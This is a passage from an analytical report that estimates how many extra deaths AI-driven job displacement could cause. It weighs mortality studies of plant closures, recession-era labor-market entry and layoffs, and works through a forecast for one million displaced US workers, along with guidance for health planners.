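Women hold about 70% of US jobs in office and administrative support but only about a quarter of jobs in computing, so the effect of AI on each sex depends on which work it takes over next. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) ranked several kinds of clerk, along with assemblers, as the occupations most likely to shrink by 2030, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Displaced women in the Swedish, Finnish and Brazilian studies had no measurable increase in mortality, so an estimate based on men would probably overstate deaths among clerks.

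For now, AI seems to affect educated workers more, which also suggests a smaller rise in deaths. In Brazil, displaced men with degrees had no increase in deaths. By Frank and colleagues' measure, AI could affect about 74% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs but only 7% in construction. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports that the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees has shrunk. This pattern could change. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, expect more than 70% of the jobs in declining occupations to be in the bottom two-fifths by pay, mainly in office support, retail and transportation.

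New entrants have no tenure to lose, and the Dutch estimate was smaller when it included men with short tenure. Savings probably help people get through a period without pay, but we can't estimate how much from the mortality studies. Young entrants usually have little saved, though some can rely on their parents.

The effects of industry and place are hard to separate. The Canadian bank RBC finds that employment has departed furthest from its earlier trend in finance, insurance and information. These industries cluster in big cities, where displaced workers have more potential employers than in a town built around a car plant. In the Great Recession, losses of factory jobs were associated with higher death rates and losses of other jobs with lower ones, so place-level estimates from factory towns are a poor basis for forecasting the effects of office job losses.

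The main reason to expect AI displacement to raise mortality more than the job losses in the older studies is that similar work may be harder to find. When one firm closes, its rivals may still need the same skills, but software that replaces a paralegal at one law firm can replace paralegals at others too. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that 6 to 16 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a central estimate of 11 million. Only about one in seven of them could move into growing work with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Pennsylvania's steelworkers had a similar problem because their whole industry was shrinking. The men in that study who lost more pay also had larger increases in mortality. The Pennsylvania study may therefore fit this kind of displacement better than the European studies.

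A growing country can more easily afford benefits and retraining for people who lose work to AI. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, or by about 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. But HCAMag reports that they also expect workers' share of output to fall from 55.5% to 50% by 2050, or to 45% with rapid progress, so the people who lose work may see little of the growth.

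### Why a hiring freeze needs different evidence

When an employer decides not to fill a post, nobody loses a job, so the number of missing jobs can't be used as N, the number of displaced people in the forecasting formula. Of the people who might have filled the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, some work elsewhere for less, some stayed in education and some are unemployed, in unknown proportions. Multiplying 1.5 million by an estimate from plant closures would treat all of them as people who had lost steady jobs.

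The harm would probably also develop differently over time. A graduate who can't get an office job doesn't go through the sudden loss that makes mortality jump after displacement, but may start on lower pay and stay behind for years. Researchers can't observe which applicants would have been hired in a better job market, so they have to compare groups who entered the market under different conditions.

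A hiring freeze also harms people laid off for other reasons, because they have fewer vacancies to apply for. It could therefore increase r for displaced workers without increasing N.

### People who started work in a recession

Schwandt and von Wachter provide the closest evidence on deaths. They used US death records from 1979 to 2016 for people born between 1960 and 1967, who started work around the recession of the early 1980s. Unemployment rose much more in some states than in others, so they could compare people who entered weak job markets with people of the same age who entered strong ones.

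Death certificates don't show when or where someone started work. People also stay in school longer or move away when jobs are scarce, and those who do may differ in health from those who don't. To avoid both problems, Schwandt and von Wachter gave everyone born in the same state and year one average unemployment rate:

entry unemployment = sum over school-leaving ages and states of (share leaving at that age) × (share living in that state at that age) × (the state's unemployment rate in that year)

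The leaving ages are 16, 18, 20 and 22. The shares come from the usual schooling and migration patterns, so a person's own response to the recession doesn't affect the result. Schwandt and von Wachter then estimated how the death rate at each age varied with entry unemployment, after removing fixed differences between ages, birth states, birth years and calendar years.

Each extra point of unemployment when people entered work lowered their deaths at ages 19 and 20 by about 0.2 per 10,000 a year, mainly through fewer fatal accidents. The effect was close to zero from the mid-20s to the mid-30s. Higher unemployment at entry began to raise deaths in the late 30s, and by age 49 each point added about 1 death per 10,000 a year. The increase per point leveled off at about 2% after age 45. For people who entered work in the 1982 recession, when unemployment was 3.9 points higher, this implies roughly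 8% higher mortality in their late 40s.

The extra deaths came from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses. There was no long-run effect on suicide. Each extra percentage point of unemployment when people entered the job market also cut their earnings by 2.5–4% at first. That loss faded within ten years, but a loss of about 1% reappeared in middle age.

Schwandt and von Wachter calculate that the 1982 entrants lose six to nine months of life expectancy, assuming that the effect continues after 49, the oldest age they observed. If it stopped there, the loss would be 0.6 months, so about 90% or more of their estimate comes from extrapolation. The effect was still growing in absolute terms, so continued harm is more plausible than a sudden stop, but its size is a guess.

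Selection bias is less of a concern than in the displacement studies, because the comparison covers everyone in a birth group and no employer chose its members. The results also changed little when Schwandt and von Wachter controlled for regional trends, current unemployment or the share of jobs in manufacturing. However, the main estimates come from only eight birth years and one deep recession. The group reached its late 30s and 40s during the opioid epidemic, and its lung cancer deaths reflect smoking habits that are now less common, so the mix of causes of death would probably differ for people entering work today.

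The 2% effect per point of unemployment applies to everyone in the age group, including the majority who found work quickly, so a forecaster has to multiply it by the expected deaths in the whole group, not by the number of missing jobs. The forecaster also has to convert the hiring freeze into points of general unemployment. A 12% fall in young people's employment in the most exposed industries is a much smaller shock than 12 points of unemployment, because entrants can look for work in other industries.

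The deaths would also come late. Someone who turns 22 in 2026 will be 38 in 2042 and 49 in 2053, so a forecast that ends in 2040 should include almost no deaths from this source. It might even include a small drop in deaths in the first few years.

The estimate may be too low for AI, because the 1982 recession ended and a drop in entry-level hiring caused by AI could be permanent. It may be too high for college graduates, because the research also included people without degrees, according to a summary by Schwandt, and the death records don't allow a reliable split by education. Women seem to be an exception to the rise in mortality after displacement, but in this research their deaths from heart, liver and lung disease increased more than men's.

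### Scattered cuts and mass layoffs

When people do lose their jobs to AI, the size of the layoff may matter. The mortality studies mostly cover closures and mass layoffs. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) also covers smaller layoffs in Sweden, where a last-in-first-out rule means that firms usually dismiss their newest workers first. Workers hired just after the cutoff lose their jobs, while those hired just before it keep theirs. The two groups are likely to be similar in other ways, and managers have little freedom to single out sick workers for dismissal.

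Cederlöf matched layoff notices to administrative records and found permanent earnings losses only among workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. After smaller layoffs, earnings recovered fully. Larger layoffs seem to lead to longer unemployment and more people leaving the workforce.

The study measures earnings, not deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that lower pay explains 50–75% of the lasting 10–15% increase in mortality among displaced workers in Pennsylvania. If the same share applies to other displaced workers, those whose pay recovers fully would have a lasting increase of about 2.5–7.5%, or possibly none. Deaths might still jump in the first year, since a sudden dismissal is stressful even for someone who later recovers financially.

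If a thousand firms each cut a few jobs because of AI, the long-run mortality estimates from mass layoffs are probably too high. They fit better if AI closes a call center that employs a large share of a town's workers.

Scattered cuts could still do as much damage as a mass layoff if they all fall on the same occupation. Workers dismissed in a small Swedish layoff presumably competed with few others for jobs that other firms still offered. If most insurers cut a few claims clerks in the same year, the clerks all compete for a shrinking number of jobs, even though each layoff is small. The number of people with similar skills looking for work in one place at once probably matters more than the size of any single layoff, though nobody has tested this for deaths.

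### Moderate and economy-wide displacement

Past estimates are a rough guide as long as most people keep their jobs and most displaced workers can find new ones within a few years. Finland's recession of the early 1990s is the most extreme case that the worker-level studies cover, and displaced workers' mortality was 9% higher after it. This is some evidence that the effect per worker doesn't have to grow sharply in a deep slump. But Finland had generous benefits and its economy recovered. In Denmark, the increase in mortality was larger where local unemployment was high.

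Economists' median forecasts stay within this range. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, partly because the population is aging. The median forecast for unemployment stayed near 5%.

The survey also included a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case the median economist expected participation to fall to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. Spread evenly, that is about 400,000 jobs a year, fewer than a typical recession destroys. But the losses might be uneven, and the number of people displaced would exceed the net loss because some would find other work.

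The tenth percentile of economists' forecasts for participation in the rapid scenario was about 45%. If aging lowers participation by the same 3.5 points as in the median forecast, AI would push around 40 million Americans out of the workforce. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but that forecast came before most of the AI progress of 2026. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter warning of possible "large-scale job displacement", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't settle the question.

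No estimate of r covers displacement on that scale, partly because comparing displaced workers with workers who kept their jobs only works if the second group is mostly unaffected. Suppose AI raises the death rate by 30% among displaced workers and by 10% among workers who keep their jobs but lose pay and security. A worker-level study would find an increase of 1.3 / 1.1 − 1, or 18%. A forecast based on it would miss some of the extra deaths among displaced workers and all of the extra deaths among workers who kept their jobs.

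Other conditions would change too, and not all in the same direction. Most displaced workers in the studies could hope for another job, but people whom AI permanently replaced could not. Tax revenue and employer health insurance depend on most adults having work. But joblessness might be less shameful if it were common, and a much richer country could replace the lost wages entirely. A forecast of deaths from economy-wide displacement depends almost completely on assumptions about these conditions, and simply applying a 10% increase in mortality to 40 million people would hide them.

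## Which estimates can go into a forecast, and what does one look like?

The best inputs are the relative increases in mortality among men who lost steady jobs when workplaces closed. A forecaster applies these increases to the death rates of the people the forecast covers. This way, if one million American workers lost their jobs in a single year, roughly 2,500 more of them would die over the next five years than if they had kept their jobs, with a plausible range of about 500 to 6,000. Methods that start from the national unemployment rate give estimates from 29,000 extra deaths to 9,000 fewer, mostly because they count deaths among people who did not lose their jobs.

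### What an estimate has to pass

A forecaster can check any published figure against five requirements:

- Something other than the workers' own health caused the job losses.
- The people in the study resemble the people in the forecast, at least in age, sex and length of service.
- The unit is clear: per displaced worker, per resident or per point of unemployment.
- The estimate states when the deaths occur.
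- The figure does not include deaths that another part of the forecast already counts.

Few estimates meet all five, but some can be adjusted.

| Estimate | Grade | Condition or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men's increase in the first five years after a closure in northern Europe | Usable | Apply the percentage, not the number of deaths |
| Pennsylvania men's increase in the first five years | Usable with adjustment | Treat it as a high case, since the slump was severe and the men had long service |
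| Men's increase in years 6–20 | Usable with adjustment | Let the range reach almost to zero, because small earlier differences in health could produce it |
| Women's increase after displacement | Usable with adjustment | Start near zero, then test the men's figure |
| Deaths among people who entered work in a slump | Usable with adjustment | Use it only for hiring freezes, and apply it to the whole age group |
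| Deaths among displaced men's partners | Stress test only | It comes from one study of one recession |
| Trade, robot and car-plant estimates | Stress test only | They cover all residents of factory areas |
| Effect of a recession on total deaths | Stress test only | Cleaner air explains part of it, and AI may not bring cleaner air |
| Effect of benefits on deaths | Stress test only | The evidence is clearer for suicide than for all deaths |
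| Extra overdose deaths | Stress test only | The number depends on the future drug supply |
| People ever laid off compared with everyone else | Not usable | Nothing rules out selection |
| Brenner's deaths per point of unemployment | Not usable | Later data contradict it |
| A fixed number of suicides or deaths of despair per point | Not usable | The direction changed from one slump to another |

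A stress test shows how much a forecast would change if an uncertain effect turned out to be real. Its result does not belong in the central estimate.

### The transfer assumption, written out

People of different ages have very different death rates, so a forecaster should divide the displaced workers into groups by age, sex and tenure. For each group g and year t:

extra deaths = N × sum over groups and years of (w_g × m_g,t × r_g,t)

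Here w_g is the group's share of the workers whom AI displaces, and m and r have the same meanings as before. The transfer assumption is then

r_g,t among AI-displaced workers = r_g,t in the study, for every group and year

This is a weaker assumption than applying the study's average to everyone, because it allows the mix of workers to differ from the study's. It requires only that a displaced man of 50 with ten years' service, for example, responds as a similar man did in the study.

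Danish results for separate age groups show why the mix matters. Browning and Heinesen report deaths over the first four years after a closure, which convert as follows:

| Age at closure | Share of displaced men | Deaths expected anyway, per 10,000 | Relative increase | Extra deaths per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–39 | 48% | 30 | 26% | 8 |
| 40–49 | 30% | 96 | 35% | 34 |
| 50–60 | 23% | 253 | 40% | 102 |

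Men aged 50 to 60 were less than a quarter of the group but accounted for almost two-thirds of the extra deaths. Applying their rate of 102 extra deaths per 10,000 to men in their twenties and thirties gives a figure about 13 times too high. The study's overall rate of 36 is also more than four times too high for these younger men. If 70% of displaced men were under 40, 20% were in their forties and 10% were older, the study's rates for each age group would give 22 extra deaths per 10,000.

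The right weight for each group when averaging r is its share of the deaths expected without job loss. Weighting the three percentages by the number of men in each group gives 32%, but the true overall increase is 36%, because older men account for more of the deaths.

It is unclear whether r rises or falls with age. In Denmark the four-year increase in mortality was smallest among the youngest men, but the interval for that group ran from −6% to 68%. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, the odds of dying two to three years after a layoff were about 120% higher for men under 45 and about 50% higher for all ages. Because the studies disagree, it is safer to use one r for all ages and let the baseline death rate vary with age.

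No study reports r for every combination of age, sex and tenure, so a forecaster can't apply the full formula. Several groups have no usable estimate at all:

- American women who lost jobs in closures or mass layoffs
- people in their early twenties, whom studies include only as part of wider age groups
- freelancers and the self-employed
- public-sector workers, whom the Danish and Finnish samples leave out
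- people who had been in a job for only a few months

The results from Brazil come closest for young men with short job tenure, but violence caused many of the deaths. For these groups, a forecaster has to use an estimate from another group and say so.

### One million displaced workers

Suppose that AI leads American employers to dismiss one million more workers than usual in one year, half of them women. The ages below are roughly those of American workers between 25 and 64, and the death rates are round numbers close to recent official ones. A published version should use the exact rates by age and sex from Ahmad and colleagues or, for final data, from Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*.

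| Age | Workers displaced | US deaths per 1,000 a year | Deaths expected anyway in year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–34 | 300,000 | 1 | 210 |
| 35–44 | 300,000 | 2 | 420 |
| 45–54 | 200,000 | 4 | 560 |
| 55–64 | 200,000 | 8 | 1,120 |

The last column is 30% lower than the population rates imply because people with jobs are healthier than average. In Pennsylvania, men who kept their jobs, aged about 48 on average, died at 3.7 per 1,000 a year in 1987–93. That is 40% below the rate for American men aged 45 to 54 at the time, which was about 6 per 1,000. The Social Security file misses some deaths, so 30% is a fairer adjustment. The gap probably shrinks as people age, which would make the later years below somewhat too low.

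About 2,310 of the million would therefore die in the first year without displacement. In the table the death rate doubles with every ten years of age, which is about 7% a year, so about 13,300 would die within five years and 96,600 within 20. (This ignores the small fall in the group's size as people die.)

The next table multiplies those deaths by the relative increases from each study. The Pennsylvania and Danish rows use separate increases for each period, and the Pennsylvania row uses the version that includes older men. The Dutch and Finnish rows use averages over the whole period. The "men only" columns assume no effect on women. They are five-eighths of the others because men account for about that share of deaths at these ages.

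| Source of r | Years 1–5, men only | Years 1–5, both sexes | Years 1–20, men only | Years 1–20, both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | 3,800 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 15,200 |
| Netherlands | 2,800 | 4,500 | – | – |
| Denmark | 2,600 | 4,200 | 6,800 | 10,800 |
| Finland, men with partners | 1,700 | 2,700 | 7,200 | 11,600 |
| Finland, men and women together | – | – | – | 11,600 |

The last row uses a hazard ratio of 1.12 for deaths up to 2010, from the preprint of *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* by Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024). The ratio was 1.17 for deaths up to 2000 and 1.09 for deaths up to 2020, so the increase in the shortest follow-up period is nearly twice that in the longest. A forecaster who applied the 17% increase to 20 years of deaths would get 16,400 extra deaths instead of 11,600.

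The preprint also shows how much estimates can vary within one study. People who lost their jobs in 1990 or 1991 had the largest increase in mortality, and those who lost them in 1994 had none. The recession was ending by then, which may have helped them find work, but the preprint does not test this.

### The same million, using the unemployment rate

The American labor force is about 171 million people, so one million more unemployed people add about 0.6 points to the unemployment rate. Suppose the rise lasts one year.

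Brenner's ratio puts extra deaths at 1.9% of a year's total for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, spread over six years. Tsai gives 3,094,593 deaths for 2025, so the ratio implies about 34,000 extra deaths if a million more people are unemployed for one year. If those deaths fall evenly over the six years, 29,000 come in the first five. If the million stayed unemployed for all five years, the five-year total would be 86,000.

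The Great Recession estimate is 0.5% fewer deaths per percentage-point rise in unemployment, or about 9,000 fewer deaths in the year (interval roughly 3,700 to 14,400). If the effect lasted five years, as it did after 2009, the total would be about 45,000 fewer deaths.

These two methods therefore differ by tens of thousands of deaths and disagree about whether deaths rise or fall. Neither result can describe the displaced workers. For Brenner's 29,000 extra deaths to be theirs, their death rate would have to more than triple for five years, and the Pennsylvania study found at most a little over a doubling in any one year. The recession estimate predicts 9,000 fewer deaths in a year when only about 2,310 of the displaced would have died anyway, so most of those 9,000 must be retirees and others who never lost a job.

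Most of the gap arises because the methods start from different numbers of deaths. The formula for displaced workers starts from 2,310 deaths, while a method that starts from unemployment applies its percentage to all 3.1 million American deaths, so a small error in that percentage changes the estimate by thousands.

Among the worker-level results, the workers' ages affect the total more than the choice of study does. With the Danish increases for both sexes, the five-year total is 4,200. It would be about 1,300 if all the displaced workers were 25 to 34, and about 10,100 if they were all 55 to 64. The total for the older group is about eight times that for the younger group, while the largest national estimate is 2.3 times the smallest. Whether women are affected changes the total by a factor of 1.6.

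Local unemployment also matters. In the first four years after a closure, men's mortality rose by 58% in Danish areas with unemployment above 9% and by 19% in other areas. Over 20 years the increases were similar, at 12% and 10%. A million layoffs in an economy with unemployment near 5% look more like closures in the lower-unemployment areas, which would reduce the Danish total by almost half.

### A range with probabilities

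The table gives probabilities for the number of extra deaths among the million displaced workers in the first five years.

| Extra deaths within five years | Probability | What would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 500 | 10% | Most find similar work quickly, or selection explains most of what the studies found |
| 500–1,500 | 20% | Only men are affected, by about as much as Danes in areas with lower unemployment |
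| 1,500–3,000 | 30% | Only men are affected, at the average European rate |
| 3,000–6,000 | 30% | Women are affected too, or men are affected as in Pennsylvania |
| Over 6,000 | 10% | Both sexes do worse than the Pennsylvania men |

The median is about 2,500 deaths, and there is an 80% chance that the number is between 500 and 6,000. These probabilities are judgments about which study fits best, not results of a calculation, and another careful forecaster could put any of them ten percentage points higher or lower.

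Selection is one reason to put 30% of the probability below 1,500, since most studies lack the firm-level controls that Bloemen and colleagues used. The main reason not to shift the forecast lower is the Pennsylvania result, which is the only American estimate with a strong design and also the largest.

Over 20 years, a reasonable median is 6,000 extra deaths, with an 80% range of about 1,000 to 15,000. The lower end corresponds to a small effect that fades after a few years, and the upper end applies the Pennsylvania increases to both sexes. This forecast is much weaker because it depends on small increases late in life that no study has measured precisely.

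Multiplying these numbers by 10 to cover ten million workers assumes the effect per worker stays the same. That might hold if employers spread the layoffs over a decade, but it probably won't if the layoffs all come in one year and push up local unemployment.

### What would move the forecast

If every state raised its maximum unemployment benefit by $100 a week, the earlier calculation suggests only about 4% fewer extra deaths, or 100 of the 2,500. A lasting fall in pay would matter more. If displaced workers permanently lost another 20% of their earnings, the long-run increase in mortality would be 5 to 10 percentage points larger. If this affected only men, it would add 2,600 to 5,200 deaths in years 6–20.

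Drug supply changes the number of overdoses. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports 44,564 deaths involving opioids in 2025, down from 55,296 the year before. At the overall overdose rate for 2025, about 200 people in a million die of an overdose each year. If displacement doubled that rate for five years, it would add about 1,000 deaths among a million displaced workers. The same doubling would add about 1,600 at the 2023 rate and 300 at the 1999 rate. The doubling is only a stress-test assumption and doesn't come from any study of displaced workers. A forecast for one state needs that state's own rate, because overdose deaths rose by at least 10% in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado in 2025 and fell by at least 25% in five other states, including Rhode Island and New York.

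A hiring freeze reduces N. If 600,000 of the million lost jobs were vacancies that employers never filled, only 400,000 people would be displaced and the median would fall from 2,500 to 1,000. The people who were never hired need a separate calculation based on Schwandt and von Wachter's study. If unemployment is 0.6 percentage points higher when 4.4 million people of the same age enter the job market, the study's estimate implies about 250 extra deaths a year once that group is in its late forties.

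### How to report it

A reader should be able to repeat the multiplication. A usable summary of the forecast would be:

> If one million American workers aged 25 to 64 lose their jobs in one year, about 2,500 more of them will die within five years than if they had kept their jobs (80% range 500 to 6,000). About 13,000 would have died anyway. The estimate assumes these workers respond much as displaced workers in Europe and Pennsylvania did. It leaves out deaths among their families and everyone else.

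The number of deaths expected anyway gives readers a sense of scale and makes clear that the 2,500 are extra deaths. The summary should also separate the forecast for displaced workers from any claim about the national death rate.

Nobody could check this forecast against national totals, because it implies only about 500 extra deaths a year, while the 4.6% fall in the US death rate in 2025 was equivalent to about 150,000 fewer deaths. Showing that AI layoffs raised or lowered national deaths would require records that link workers to their employers and to death certificates.

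A forecaster should describe some effects in words, with their likely direction, rather than put a number on them, because multiplying a guess by a large population would be misleading. These effects include deaths from displacement across a whole economy, from the loss of tax revenue or employer health insurance, and from changes in air pollution that nobody has tied to AI. They also include losses of life expectancy. The Pennsylvania estimates imply about 1.5 million lost years of life for every million displaced workers, but they depend heavily on extrapolation.

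### What health planners can do with it

Planners working with one closure need smaller numbers. Davies, Homolova and colleagues (2018), in *Health and mass unemployment events*, offer a framework for this. They argue that governments have emergency plans for floods but not for the loss of a large employer. They reviewed 108 publications and interviewed 23 people about 12 closures and cutbacks in eight countries, then set out eight steps:

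1. Identify areas that depend on an employer at risk.
2. Get early warning of how many workers will go, and what skills they have.
3. Bring health services and community groups into the response from the start.
4. Offer help with jobs, money and health together.
5. Give more help, for longer, to those who need it most.
6. Extend support to families.
7. Support the wider community, including suppliers' workers.
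8. Evaluate the response, including its effects on health.

One of the 12 cases was the British carmaker MG Rover, which shed 6,300 jobs between 2000 and 2005. If all 6,300 workers had been men like those in the Danish study, about 64 would have died within four years anyway, and the job losses would have added about 23 deaths. Hospitals would also have admitted about 16 more men for mental illness and 9 more for alcohol-related disease. A local health service could plan for extra patients on that scale, but it would have trouble detecting 23 extra deaths in its own statistics.

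The timing of the deaths matters more than the total, because about 10 of the 23 would come in the first year, and support that starts six months after the closure would be too late for many of those. This favors the early steps of the framework. Heart disease and stroke caused most of the extra deaths in Denmark, so blood pressure checks before the closing date may be as useful as counseling, though nobody has tested either in this setting.

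The framework's advice on targeting is mostly consistent with the mortality evidence. Davies and colleagues recommend focusing on older workers, unskilled workers and people who can't easily move, because they are most likely to stay unemployed. Older workers also have the most extra deaths per person in the near term. One interviewee said that after cuts at Mitsubishi's plant in Australia, about a third of the workers found reasonably secure jobs, a third found less secure ones and a third struggled. Some responses to layoffs included help for families, but few families used it, probably because they didn't know about it. The Finnish finding that displaced men's partners also died sooner is a reason to try harder to reach families.

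Planners should be careful with the framework's table of health risks, which gives hazard ratios for death of 1.79 after one year, 1.35 after four and 1.11 "20 years later". These are so close to the Danish figures that they probably come from the same study, in which case the 1.11 is an average over 20 years, not the ratio in year 20.

Davies and colleagues reviewed only industrial job losses, and their plan starts with an event that has a date and a place. A hiring freeze has neither, and if hundreds of firms each dismiss a few clerks, no single firm's layoffs will trigger a response. Planners could instead track unemployment claims by occupation and area, and act when many people with the same skills lose work within a few months.

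There is also no evidence yet that following the eight steps prevents deaths. Health agencies could test this by introducing the support in some places before others and comparing displaced workers' hospital and death records. One closure would be far too small to show an effect, since even among 6,300 workers there would be only about 23 extra deaths to prevent. Agencies would have to pool results from many closures.
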